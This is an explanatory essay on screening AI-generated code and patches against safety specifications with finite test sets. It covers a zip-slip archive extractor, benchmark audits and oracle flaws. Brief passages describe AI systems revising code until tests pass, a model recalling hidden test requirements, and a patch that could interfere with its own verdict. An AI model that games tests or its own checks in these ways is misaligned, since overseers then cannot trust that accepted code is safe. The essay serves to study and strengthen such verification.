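# Screening AI-generated programs and patches against safety specifications with finite test sets

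## How large numbers of AI-generated programs are screened

AI systems that write code can produce many different programs for the same task, often far more than anyone has time to read. Developers therefore use a script to run each program on a limited set of inputs, discard the ones that misbehave and keep the rest. Programmers have long tested software this way, but with AI one task may now yield hundreds or thousands of programs, and quite possibly nobody has read any of them before the tests pick one. When the requirement concerns safety, the value of this screening depends on the inference that a program that passed the tests will behave correctly on every input.

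A *candidate* is a program, patch or policy (a rule that chooses actions or permissions) that an AI system has produced and that has not yet been accepted or rejected. A *specification* states what a candidate must do, or must never do, on every permitted input. A *test set* is a finite collection of inputs, each with an *oracle* that judges the result. An oracle can be an assertion in the test code, a crash detector, a reference program or a person.

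### Three versions of an archive extractor

The Java library plexus-utils, which many tools for the Maven build system use, contains a class called Expand that unpacks archives into a target directory. Whoever makes an archive chooses the names of the files in it. Two dots in a name mean "one directory up", so an extractor that doesn't check names will write a file called `../escape.txt` next to the target directory instead of inside it. Security researchers call this attack zip slip, and an attacker may be able to use it to run their own code.

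The specification requires that the extractor never write a file outside the target directory, whatever archive it receives. This is a *safety specification*, meaning that it rules out a bad event, so one finite run is enough to show a violation.

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing vulnerabilities, describes three successive versions of the extractor. These versions are natural candidates for one task.

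The original version had no check. In a Fedora bug report from that period, *plexus-utils*, the reporter pointed out the missing check and proposed removing the class because it seemed to have no users left, "not even a test case". Sonatype's *CVE-2022-4244* (2024) records the flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

In 2016 the project added a check to the extractor that rejected any entry unless the file's absolute path began with the target directory's absolute path.

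The 2025 version converts both paths to canonical form, then requires the file's path to begin with the target's path plus a separator, the slash that ends a directory name. openSUSE's *File plexus-utils-CVE-2025-67030.patch of Package plexus-utils* (2025) reproduces the full patch, which lists GitHub's coding agent Copilot as its author and a developer's account as co-author. So at least one of the three candidates came from an AI system during ordinary maintenance.

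The 2025 check differs from the 2016 check by one character, a slash added to the end of the target path. The slash matters because the checks compare paths character by character, without regard to directory boundaries. Suppose the target is `/tmp/extract`. The 2016 check refuses the entry `../../evil.txt` because it resolves to `/evil.txt`, which does not begin with `/tmp/extract`. It also refuses any other entry that resolves to a location above the target. But it accepts `../extract-evil/evil.txt`, which resolves to `/tmp/extract-evil/evil.txt` and does begin with `/tmp/extract`, so the file lands in a sibling directory. The 2025 check refuses this entry because `/tmp/extract` is followed by a hyphen instead of a slash.

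The 2025 patch came with four tests. Following each one through the code by hand gives these verdicts:

| Test | Archive entry | No check | 2016 check | 2025 check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file | `subdir/normal.txt` | pass | pass | pass |
| Parent path | `../../evil.txt` | fail | pass | pass |
| Absolute path | `/tmp/evil-absolute.txt` | fail | pass | pass |
| Sibling name | `../extract-evil/evil.txt` | fail | fail | pass |

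A screen with only the first three rows would accept the 2016 version. This would be a *false acceptance*, in which a candidate passes although it violates the specification. The entry in the fourth row is a *counterexample*, an input on which the candidate violates the specification. Only this entry distinguishes the 2016 check from the 2025 one. The second fix came more than nine years after the first. According to *CVE-2025-67030* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), the remaining vulnerability has a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and is fixed in releases 3.6.1 and 4.0.3.

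The opposite error is a *false rejection*, when a candidate fails the tests although it satisfies the specification. A fourth candidate might silently skip every entry that points outside the target and unpack the rest. It would never write outside the target, but all three attack tests would reject it because each passes only if the extractor throws an exception. The developers may well want the exception, but the safety specification doesn't require it.

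The oracle in the parent-path test also has a small flaw. Besides the exception, the test checks that no file `evil.txt` has appeared, but it checks one directory too low: the entry climbs two levels, and the test inspects only the first. A candidate that wrote the file and then threw an exception would pass. (The other two attack tests inspect the right place and would catch it.)

The 2025 version passes all four tests but still fails when the target is the root directory. That directory's path is already a single slash, so the check compares against a double slash and refuses every ordinary entry. This breaks no safety rule, because refused files are never written, but it makes the extractor useless for that directory, and none of the four tests would reveal the problem.

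### From thousands of candidates to one

A developer can read the code of three candidates, but screening thousands usually means running the quickest checks first. The system generates the candidates, a compiler or syntax checker discards those that can't run, and a few quick tests discard most of the rest. The full test set then runs on whatever is left. Several candidates may pass, so the pipeline groups identical ones or ranks them by some score, and a person reviews the one selected. Real pipelines often leave out a stage or two.

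The first stage has involved large numbers of programs for some time. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) note that AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests, kept improving up to a million samples per problem. Their own experiments used up to 10,000. On CodeContests, a collection of contest problems with input-output tests, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, where fixes for real issues in GitHub projects are checked with the projects' own unit tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250.

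"Solved" on these two collections means that at least one attempt passed the tests. If *c* out of *N* candidates for a problem pass, the chance that *k* of them, drawn at random, include a passing one is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* items from *n*. With two passing programs among 10,000, one draw finds a passing program with probability 0.02%, and drawing all 10,000 finds one for certain. Nothing in the formula separates a correct program from a wrong one that slipped past the tests. When only two in ten thousand pass, it matters a good deal which they are.

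Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) measured the later stages of screening in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*. They drew 128 programs per problem from Qwen 2.5 Coder models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and compared ways of picking one. Checking syntax removed about 1.3% of candidates on average, and a tool that looks for common coding errors removed 2.6%. Running the first ten tests of each CodeContests problem removed 90% to 97%. A second neural model then ranked the remaining programs by reading them, without running them.

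The table gives CodeContests results for the 7-billion-parameter generator and a 1.5-billion-parameter ranker. The accuracy column is the chance that the method's top-ranked program out of 64 random candidates is correct. Majority vote picks the program that appears most often after formatting differences are removed.

| Method | Accuracy | Programs per second |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote alone | 2.55% | 64,778 |
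| Ranker alone | 6.34% | 22.5 |
| First test, then ranker | 16.86% | 58.4 |
| First 10 tests, then ranker | 18.06% | 65.8 |
| First 10 tests, then majority vote | 17.12% | 120.9 |
| Full test set | 20.69% | 2.95 |

Most of the gain comes from the first test. Going from one test to ten adds a little over a point, and after ten tests the ranker beats a majority vote by less than one point while running at about half the speed. Judging code by how plausible it looks is a poor substitute for running it, at least with rankers this small. Orlanski and colleagues found that their ranker gave high scores to programs with one-character errors, such as ordinary division where the problem needs integer division, and a single run exposes many of these. A cheap filter and a ranker also cut the cost of judging 100,000 programs from about $28 with the full test set to between $1.30 and $2.40, at January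 2026 cloud prices.

Orlanski and colleagues checked whether the first tests of each problem just happened to be good ones by drawing random subsets of the tests for programs from the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. The choice of subset made little difference. They concluded that wrong programs from language models mostly fail broadly and not on particular edge cases, so nearly any test will catch them. In one of their examples, the problem is to say whether a string consists of some shorter string written exactly twice. The wrong program accepts any number of repetitions, so it answers yes to "aaa", which is in the sample input printed with the problem.

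A few tests, even randomly chosen ones, eliminate most of the wrong programs with little effort. However, there are several reasons not to rely on this too heavily.

More than half of the programs that pass ten random tests still appear to be faulty. The experimenters report a false positive rate of 60.1% for the smaller model and 51.2% for the larger. This rate is probably the share of passing programs that are wrong. It could also be read as the share of wrong programs that pass, but that is hard to reconcile with a filter that removes nine in ten candidates.

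How much the filter removes also depends on how bad the candidates are. For the 7-billion-parameter model, ten tests removed 93% of the generated text on CodeContests but only 19% on HumanEval, whose problems are much easier. Better generators should produce fewer of the broad failures that any test catches, so a larger proportion of the remaining failures would be narrow. The Qwen 2.5 models date from 2024, and all the problems were single-file Python exercises. It is not known whether the results hold for large repositories.

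In this experiment, Orlanski and colleagues define a correct program as one that passes the full test set. This is reasonable for comparing speeds, but it counts a program as a success even if it has a fault that the full set doesn't test for. The 2016 extractor would be such a program if the full set contained only ordinary attacks. It handles normal archives, parent paths and absolute paths correctly but fails on directory names of one particular form, so a fast filter would keep it and a ranker would probably score it highly.

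Even careful human review can accept patches that remain open to attack. In Iranmanesh and colleagues' pipeline for security patches, each patch first had to build, block the attacks found during the repair and preserve behaviour that had worked before. Two people then checked it independently for a fixed list of problems, including weakened security logic and tampering with tests, without knowing which model or configuration had produced it. They rejected one of the 99 patches they reviewed, but attacks held back for the evaluation later succeeded against some of the patches they had accepted.

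### From "passed" to "meets the specification"

A passing run shows how one candidate behaved on one input. The specification covers every permitted input, and for the extractor the number of possible archives is practically unlimited. A machine-checked proof can cover them all, under its own assumptions, but a test set can't. Concluding that a candidate meets the specification because it passed therefore requires four premises beyond the test results.

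1. **The oracle is right.** A pass has to mean that the run was acceptable, and a fail that it wasn't. This goes wrong more often than one might expect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had flaky tests, which give different verdicts on the same candidate from one run to the next. In CodeContests they ran the solutions that the collection itself lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems some of these failed. Some problems allow several right answers where the tests accept only one, and some test inputs break the problem's own rules. Those are false rejections. The misplaced file check in the extractor's parent-path test is a flaw in the other direction.

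2. **Few faulty candidates slip through by chance.** A faulty program fails on some inputs and works on others, so it can pass a random test set by luck. For one candidate the risk may be negligible. But if 10,000 faulty candidates each have one chance in a thousand of passing, about ten will pass, and nothing in the test results marks them out from the correct ones.

3. **The inputs reach the faults.** Luck has nothing to do with the 2016 extractor. Its developers could have run a million archives full of `../` chains leading above the target, and the check would have refused every one correctly. The fault shows only when the name of another directory extends the name of the target, and more tests of the same sort never produce that case. Here the oracle may be perfect and the candidate may be the only one, and the conclusion is still false.

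4. **The tests did not shape the candidates.** A pass is informative to the extent that a faulty candidate would probably have failed. If the system that wrote the candidate had the tests in view, or kept revising until they passed, a faulty candidate may pass simply because the process aimed at passing. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe this problem in vulnerability repair, where the same exploit often guides the patch and then certifies it. The 2025 extractor is a mild case. Its check and its four tests arrived in the same commit, sibling test included, so its clean record on those four says less than the same record would on tests from someone who had never seen the patch.

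## What a safety specification says and how a run is judged

No test can refute some specifications, however good the oracle is. For the rest, the verdict is only as reliable as the oracle.

### What a single run can refute

Specifications are usually sorted into safety and liveness properties, a distinction that comes from work on programs in which several processes run at once. The processes' steps can interleave in too many orders for anyone to test them all. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties one has to prove about such programs into two kinds. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. In one of the paper's examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. "The producer never puts a message into a full buffer" is a safety property,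 and "The consumer eventually takes out every message" would be a liveness property.

Lamport illustrates safety in this sense with partial correctness, which means that a program started on a correct input never stops with a wrong output. A sorting function that returns an unsorted list therefore violates a safety property, whether or not the error causes harm.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the two ideas exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which a program that stops simply repeats its last state forever. A property *P* is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to *P*. Then:

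- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning α such that αβ is outside *P* for every continuation β.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that αβ is in *P*.

The extractor must never write outside its target directory. Once it has written `/tmp/extract-evil/evil.txt`, it has violated that requirement, even if it deletes the file a second later. The run up to that write is the α of the first definition. By contrast, a tester who stops a run after an hour hasn't shown that the extractor violates the requirement to eventually finish, because the run might have finished in the next minute.

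Test scripts get round this with a time limit. "Finishes within ten seconds" is a safety property, because once a run has passed ten seconds, nothing it does later can satisfy the limit. But this is a different specification from the original, and the clock is now part of the oracle. Timings can be unreliable. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran unchanged programs on machines that were also training a model. Each program's rank among a fixed set of human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. A correct candidate close to its time limit could easily pass on one run and fail on the next. The team moved the runs to separate, isolated machines, where the short-run variation was small.

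Many requirements mix the two kinds. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a program is totally correct if it never stops with a wrong output (safety) and eventually stops (liveness). The split matters for a safety screen because a program that does nothing usually satisfies the safety part. For instance, an extractor that refuses every archive never writes outside its target. This is why the 2025 patch needed a test with an ordinary file as well as three attacks.

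### Requirements on pairs of runs

Some security requirements fit neither definition, because no single run can violate them. Suppose an extractor refuses an entry outside its target with the message "file exists" if a file is already at that location, and "access denied" if not. Either message is harmless by itself, but an attacker who can send archives and read the messages can find out which files are on the server. To show the leak, a tester has to run the extractor on the same archive twice, once with the file in place and once without it, and compare the messages.

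*Hyperproperties*, by Clarkson and Schneider, defines a hyperproperty as a requirement on a program's whole set of runs. One example is *noninterference*, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. Another is a limit on mean response time, since one slow run doesn't show that the average is too high.

A test set can refute noninterference, because two runs are enough to show a violation. However, the oracle has to compare the runs instead of judging each one alone. The tester also has to keep the clock and any random numbers the same in both runs, so that harmless differences don't look like leaks.

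Checking that a candidate does only what a trusted design permits is also not enough. As Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* points out, restricting a secure system to some of its permitted behaviours can make it insecure. For example, if a design has a service return a random four-digit number, a candidate that always returns the user's PIN never produces a forbidden output, but it reveals the PIN every time.

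### Kinds of oracle

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys ways of deciding whether an outcome is right. It defines the *test oracle problem* as the challenge of telling the desired behaviour for an input from potentially incorrect behaviour, and describes it as a bottleneck for automated testing. Without an automated oracle, a person has to judge the result of every test, and a computer can produce a million inputs overnight. *Test Oracles*, a university lecture by Gay (2016), assesses an oracle by its cost, the accuracy of its verdicts and how many tests it can judge. The common kinds of oracle differ a lot on all three.

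The simplest oracle is a stored answer for each input. *CODESPECBENCH* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses an exercise in which a program receives a list of numbers and a target, and returns the positions of the two numbers that add up to the target. For the list 3, 2, 4 and the target 6, the stored answer is [1, 2], counting from zero. A candidate that returns [2, 1] has found the same pair, but a plain comparison rejects it. The comparison also checks only the returned value, so a candidate could delete files, return [1, 2] and still pass. This method works only for inputs whose answers have already been worked out.

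An assertion states a condition on the result instead of the result itself. A *contract* combines a *precondition*, which limits the permitted inputs, with a *postcondition*, which the outcome must meet. In Chen and colleagues' contract for the exercise, the precondition requires at least two whole numbers and exactly one matching pair. The postcondition requires two different positions within the list whose numbers add up to the target. This accepts both [1, 2] and [2, 1] and works on any permitted list. However, a candidate could pass by overwriting the list with 0, 6, 4 and returning [0, 1], unless the test script kept a copy of the original list to check against. A contract can also be too strict. If the postcondition required the smaller position first, it would reject [2, 1], just as comparison with the stored answer does. Barr and colleagues also cover metamorphic testing, which checks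 a relation between several runs. For example, shuffling a list before sorting it shouldn't change the result, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct sorted list.

Crash detectors work without information about the task. They look for exceptions, abnormal exits and crashes, which *The Test Oracle Problem*, a set of course notes, treats as signs of trouble in almost any program. Memory-error detectors also check each memory access, so they can stop a run that reads past the end of a buffer even if the program would have continued. These oracles suit huge numbers of random inputs, but they miss any fault that leaves the program running normally. On the archive entry `../../evil.txt`, the extractor with no check writes the file and exits normally, while the 2025 version throws an exception. A detector that counts every uncaught exception as a failure would accept the vulnerable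 extractor and reject the repaired one.

A tester can run the candidate and a trusted reference program on the same input and compare the results. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, used this method on AI-written patches, with the developers' own fix (the "gold patch") as the reference. In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The original test only tried rows missing both the x and y values. A patch from an IBM coding agent removed missing values from x and y separately, and it passed. When Yu and colleagues added an input in which only x had a missing value, the agent's patch produced columns of different lengths and stopped with an error, while the gold patch dropped the whole row and continued.

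A comparison of this kind finds differences, which aren't necessarily errors in the candidate. If the 2016 extractor served as the reference, the comparison would flag the correct 2025 version for refusing the sibling directory. It would also miss any fault that the candidate and the reference share. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, adds that two correct programs may handle unspecified inputs differently or return different permissible outputs. Comparing the text of the patches instead of their behaviour would be worse. The review cites a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in code from the developers' versions.

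People can apply requirements that nobody wrote down. A reviewer might object to the 2025 extractor's failure on the root directory, although no test or safety rule covers it. But *A Survey on Test Oracles* calls human oracles "error-prone, slow, and very expensive", and even a careful review can miss many problems. For example, 93 developers screened the original SWE-bench collection for unfair tests and vague descriptions to produce SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks. Yu and colleagues later found 26 tasks in it whose tests were too weak to catch wrong patches.

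A language model can also read a requirement in ordinary language, and can do so for thousands of candidates. It may accept faulty code because it looks right, as Orlanski and colleagues' small rankers did with code containing one-character errors, or misread an unusual solution and reject it. If the model also wrote the candidate, it may repeat its misreading of the task when judging it. Little direct evidence compares such judges with people, though one of OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks offers a partial comparison.

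### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that the company's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked every problem they raised. Of the audited tasks, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or description.

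In 35.5% of the sample, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one task asks for a diagram tool to use type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was missing from the description. One such task came from a change that fixed three separate problems with a mathematical function, but the description mentions only one of them. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

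The 59.4% figure represents 82 of the 138 audited tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Nobody audited the other 362 this way. The sample favored tasks that looked hard, so it was more likely to include tasks whose tests reject correct programs than tasks whose tests accept wrong ones, which tend to look easy. The audit is therefore good evidence of false rejection but provides very little evidence about false acceptance.

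An unfair test can also pass a candidate from a model that remembers the original fix and fail an equally good candidate from a model that doesn't. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 of the web framework Django.

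OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these in detail, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. An independent audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is broadly consistent with OpenAI's estimate, which also counts tasks whose tests are too lenient.

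The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the top model must have passed at least roughly a third of the broken ones. Some of those broken tasks have tests that let incomplete fixes through. In others, the model presumably guessed or remembered the hidden requirement.

The audit also allows a comparison of AI and human judges. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agents. The agents may therefore be less likely to notice that a wrong program would pass a test, which is the more dangerous mistake when the requirement concerns safety. However, both groups judged tasks, not runs, and nobody knows which was more accurate.

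### Faults in the software that reads the results

Even good tests can lead to a wrong verdict if a script misreads their output. SWE-bench saves the output of each test run as a text log, and a parser, 23 lines of code on average, searches the log for the names of the tests that passed. Yu and colleagues found that many of these names were wrong. In one Django log, a test's name is on one line and the next line, "Regression for #9362 ... ok", contains its description. The parser recorded "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. In another Django task, it misread 55 tests.

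Yu and colleagues repaired the parser and rebuilt the lists of tests that a patch must pass. The lists changed for 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and for 271 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Without any new tests, the rebuilt lists exposed 64 wrong patches on Lite and 79 on Verified that the benchmark had recorded as passing.

They then had GPT-4o write additional tests and compared the AI-written patches with the gold patches on them. Two of the researchers examined every disagreement by hand. They found inadequate tests in 23 Lite tasks and 26 Verified tasks. On those tasks, 170 of the 599 passing patches in Lite and 92 of the 584 in Verified were wrong. These proportions apply only to tasks with known gaps in their tests, so they don't give the error rate among accepted patches in general. The method can't find gaps in the tests for tasks that no AI system has yet passed, because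 it needs a passing patch to compare with the gold one.

Together, the two corrections changed the top of the Verified leaderboard. Amazon's coding agent had led its rival devlo by 55% to 54.2%, but afterwards both scored 53.6%.

Wu and colleagues describe an older experiment in repairing the interpreter for the programming language PHP. The patched interpreter was used to help judge its own tests, so a faulty patch could interfere with its own verdict.

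### Can language models write the oracle?

Because tests are often flawed, one option is to ask an AI system to write a better oracle from the task description. Chen and colleagues measured how well 15 models do this. Each model wrote preconditions and postconditions as Python functions for 2,494 self-contained programming exercises and the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

A set of conditions passed only if it accepted every valid test case and rejected every invalid one. For the exercises, the invalid cases included wrong outputs from faulty AI-written programs, so they resemble the errors that screening would need to catch. For the SWE-bench tasks, the conditions had to accept runs of the repaired software and reject runs that exposed the original bug. The table shows the results for four of the strongest models as percentages of tasks.

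| Model | Exercises: accepts all valid | Exercises: rejects all invalid | Exercises: both | SWE-bench: accepts all valid | SWE-bench: rejects all invalid | SWE-bench: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0 | 59.7 | 47.0 | 19.6 | 45.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 52.8 | 46.2 | 30.8 | 53.0 | 18.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.0 | 46.0 | 40.5 | 37.4 | 57.2 | 20.2 |
| GPT-5 | 75.1 | 52.4 | 40.2 | 18.8 | 58.6 | 8.6 |

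On small exercises the models wrote conditions that were too loose, so a screen built on them would accept wrong programs. The screen would reject good programs on large projects, where the conditions were mostly too strict or broken. Many of the failures on large projects happened because the models did not find the surrounding code or used it incorrectly.

The same models were much better at writing code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 77.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, according to its developer, but wrote acceptable conditions for only about a fifth of them. This comparison is rough because the 77.2% figure comes from a separate report, and because a single wrong verdict among a task's hundred or more tests fails a set of conditions. Any remaining flaws in the benchmark's tests also affect the SWE-bench results, although Chen and colleagues used Yu and colleagues' improved tests. All four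 models date from 2025, and current models may well do better.

Imperfect conditions can still be useful if nobody treats them as final. Chen and colleagues had the model Qwen3-32B write ten solutions to each exercise, together with its own conditions and five test inputs, and ranked the solutions by how often they met the conditions. The top-ranked solution was correct in 73.9% of cases, compared with 71.2% for a random choice. The gain was small, but ranking keeps every candidate, so poor conditions can't eliminate all the correct ones.

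### What a stricter oracle costs

Making an oracle stricter usually removes faulty candidates but also some correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are correct, a lenient oracle might accept all 100 along with 90 of the 900 faulty ones, so 53% of the 190 that pass are correct. A stricter oracle might accept only 9 of the faulty candidates but reject 40 of the correct ones, so 87% of the 69 that pass are correct. A developer who needs just one program should prefer the stricter oracle, especially if a faulty program could do serious damage.

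This works as long as some correct candidates survive, but the expected number of survivors can be misleading because false rejections tend to be correlated. If the tests import `get_annotation` and the description never mentions it, a thousand correct patches may all fail for the same reason, and generating another thousand from the same model probably won't help. Extra tests also take time to run, and Wu and colleagues note that under a fixed budget, extra tests can reduce the number of correct repairs a system finds.

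The extractor's attack tests could avoid some wrong verdicts by comparing the file system outside the target directory before and after each run, instead of requiring an exception. They would then accept the version that silently skips dangerous entries and catch the misplaced `evil.txt` that the current parent-path test overlooks. This would check the safety specification more strictly without requiring a particular response to an attack. The verdict could still be wrong if another program wrote a file during the test, or if the candidate deleted its own file before the second comparison snapshot.

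When a specification is vague, there may be no correct verdict on a program. Chambon and colleagues found that when a new test fails a solution previously labelled correct, the test may be invalid, the label may be wrong or the problem itself may be unsuitable. After they removed doubtful tests, solutions and problems, 2,723 of the original 12,275 programming problems remained. PatchDiff, a study that compares AI-written patches with the developers' own, inspected the differences by hand and used a separate label for patches that remained undecided. A screening pipeline could also label such candidates separately and send them to a person, but with thousands of candidates the queue may become very long.

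## How counterexamples reject candidates

One unacceptable run is enough to reject a candidate, however many acceptable runs came before it.

Suppose a program controls a machine's motor, and the specification requires that the motor never run while the guard is open or the temperature is above 90 °C. One candidate mistakenly uses a limit of 100 °C. A tester could try it at every whole-number temperature from −40 to 90 °C and from 101 to 500 °C, with the guard open and then closed, and record more than a thousand passes, but a single run at 95 °C with the guard closed would be enough to reject it.

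A failing run counts against a candidate only if the specification permits the input, the oracle judges the outcome correctly, and the run actually tested the candidate. In Iranmanesh and colleagues' pipeline for security patches, a script runs each exploit and records whether the attack worked, the patch blocked it, or the run was inconclusive. Timeouts, failed builds and missing test files are inconclusive and do not count in the patch's favor. If the script could record only the first two results, a patch that broke the build could appear to have stopped the attack.

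### A table of candidates and inputs

The table below has seven candidates for the motor controller and four test inputs. A cross means the input rejects the candidate because the motor runs when it shouldn't.

| Candidate stops the motor if... | Guard open, 20 °C | Guard closed, 95 °C | Guard closed, 120 °C | Guard open, 120 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: guard open or above 90 °C | | | | |
| B: above 90 °C | × | | | |
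| C: guard open | | × | × | |
| D: guard open or above 100 °C | | × | | |
| E: guard open and above 90 °C | × | × | × | |
| F: never | × | × | × | × |
| G: guard open or above 90 °C, but not both | | | | × |

Only A is correct. The last input rejects just two candidates, even though it looks like the most dangerous situation, because most of the faulty programs still have one working check and either check stops the motor. The input at 120 °C with the guard closed is redundant here because the input at 95 °C rejects the same candidates plus D. The other three inputs reject all six faulty candidates. All three are needed because B, D and G each fail on only one of the four inputs, a different one for each.

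Finding the fewest inputs that together reject every faulty candidate is an instance of the *set-cover problem*. Each input *x* covers the set *R*(*x*) of faulty candidates that it rejects, and the chosen sets must together contain every faulty candidate.

An obvious method is to choose the input that rejects the most candidates, then the one that rejects the most of the remainder, and so on. This doesn't always give the smallest set of inputs. Suppose the faulty candidates are numbered 1 to 6. One input rejects 1, 2, 3 and 4, another rejects 1, 3 and 5, and a third rejects 2, 4 and 6. The method chooses the first input and then has to use the other two as well, although those two would have been enough on their own. But a standard result on set cover shows that the method uses at most about 1 + ln *m* times the minimum number of inputs for *m* faulty candidates, or about eight times the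 minimum for a thousand.

Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, prove that finding the smallest test set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Their proof turns any set-cover problem into a screening problem. It creates one faulty program for each element to be covered, one input for each available set, and one correct program. A faulty program fails on an input exactly when that input's set contains that program's element. A fast algorithm for finding the smallest test set would therefore also solve every set-cover problem quickly.

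In practice this is rarely the main difficulty. Filling in the table requires running every candidate on every input, which already completes the screening. A smaller test set saves time only if the developers reuse it, and that creates a different problem.

### A test set for every finite pool

A *separating test set* is one that every correct candidate in a pool passes and every faulty candidate fails. Every finite pool has one, because each faulty candidate violates the specification on at least one permitted input. Choosing one such input for each of the *m* faulty candidates gives a separating test set of at most *m* inputs.

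The argument works even if there are infinitely many possible inputs. It assumes that the oracle is right, that each candidate always behaves the same way on the same input, and that one run can show a violation. (For noninterference, each test would be a pair of runs.) Sometimes the test set needs all *m* inputs, for example if each faulty candidate fails on only one input and no two fail on the same one.

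For 10,000 candidates, then, some set of at most 10,000 inputs would perfectly separate the good ones from the bad. But the proof gives no way to find those inputs, and choosing an input on which a candidate fails requires finding the candidate's fault first.

The order of the quantifiers also matters. These two statements look similar:

- For every finite pool, there is a finite test set that rejects every faulty candidate in the pool.
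- There is a finite test set that rejects every faulty candidate that anyone could ever write.

A candidate that fails a test violates the safety specification, so one counterexample is enough to reject it. Passing every test doesn't show that a candidate is safe if the test set leaves out a dangerous input. For example, someone could write a program that behaves like a safe one on every other input but runs a motor on that one, where the specification requires the motor to stay off.

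A less contrived candidate can also pass the tests. Suppose the developers keep the three useful inputs from the table and drop the one at 120 °C with the guard closed as redundant. A new candidate, H, stops the motor if the guard is open or the temperature is between 90 and 100 °C, perhaps because its author assumed that a separate cutoff handled anything hotter. H passes all three tests, but the dropped input would have rejected it. If an AI system generates a thousand more candidates after the tests are complete, the separating set for the original pool is not guaranteed to reject every incorrect one.

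### Counterexample-guided synthesis

A system can search for a new counterexample each time it has a new candidate, instead of fixing the test set in advance. This is the idea behind *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) is the usual reference. A programmer writes a partial program, or sketch, with holes for the details. In the simplest example from *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012), the sketch multiplies *x* by an unknown constant and the specification requires the result to equal *x* + *x*, so the system fills the hole with 2.

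For harder sketches, the system needs a candidate that works on every input, and there may be 2³² inputs or more. Handling them all at once is usually impractical. *Selecting Representative Examples for Program Synthesis* (2017) notes that building and maintaining the constraints for a large number of examples is a serious overhead, and calls the counterexample loop the standard way to limit them. The loop works as follows:

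1. Start a collection of inputs with one random input.
2. Find a candidate that meets the specification on every input in the collection. If none exists, stop, because no program of the permitted form can meet the specification.
3. Give the candidate to a verifier, which searches for an input on which it fails. If there is none, return the candidate.
4. Otherwise, add the counterexample to the collection and go back to step 2.

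Suppose the first input for the seven motor controllers is an open guard at 20 °C, which rejects B, E and F. The system proposes C, and the verifier finds that C fails at 120 °C with the guard closed. D passes both inputs, so the system proposes D, and the verifier finds that it fails at 95 °C. The system then proposes G, which fails at 120 °C with the guard open. Only A remains, and the verifier finds no failure. If the verifier had returned the 95 °C input when it checked C, that input would have rejected both C and D, and the search would have taken one fewer round.

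If there are only *N* possible candidates, the loop must stop after at most *N* counterexamples. Each counterexample permanently rejects at least the current candidate, because every later candidate must pass all the collected inputs. Each counterexample is also a new input, since the candidate had already passed all the old ones, so there can't be more counterexamples than possible inputs. Solar-Lezama gives the larger of these two numbers as the bound, but both limits hold, so the smaller one applies.

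With infinitely many candidates, the loop may never stop. One of Solar-Lezama's examples asks for a whole number whose binary digits alternate between 0 and 1 forever. No such number exists, but a longer candidate can always match more of the digits, so there is always another one to try.

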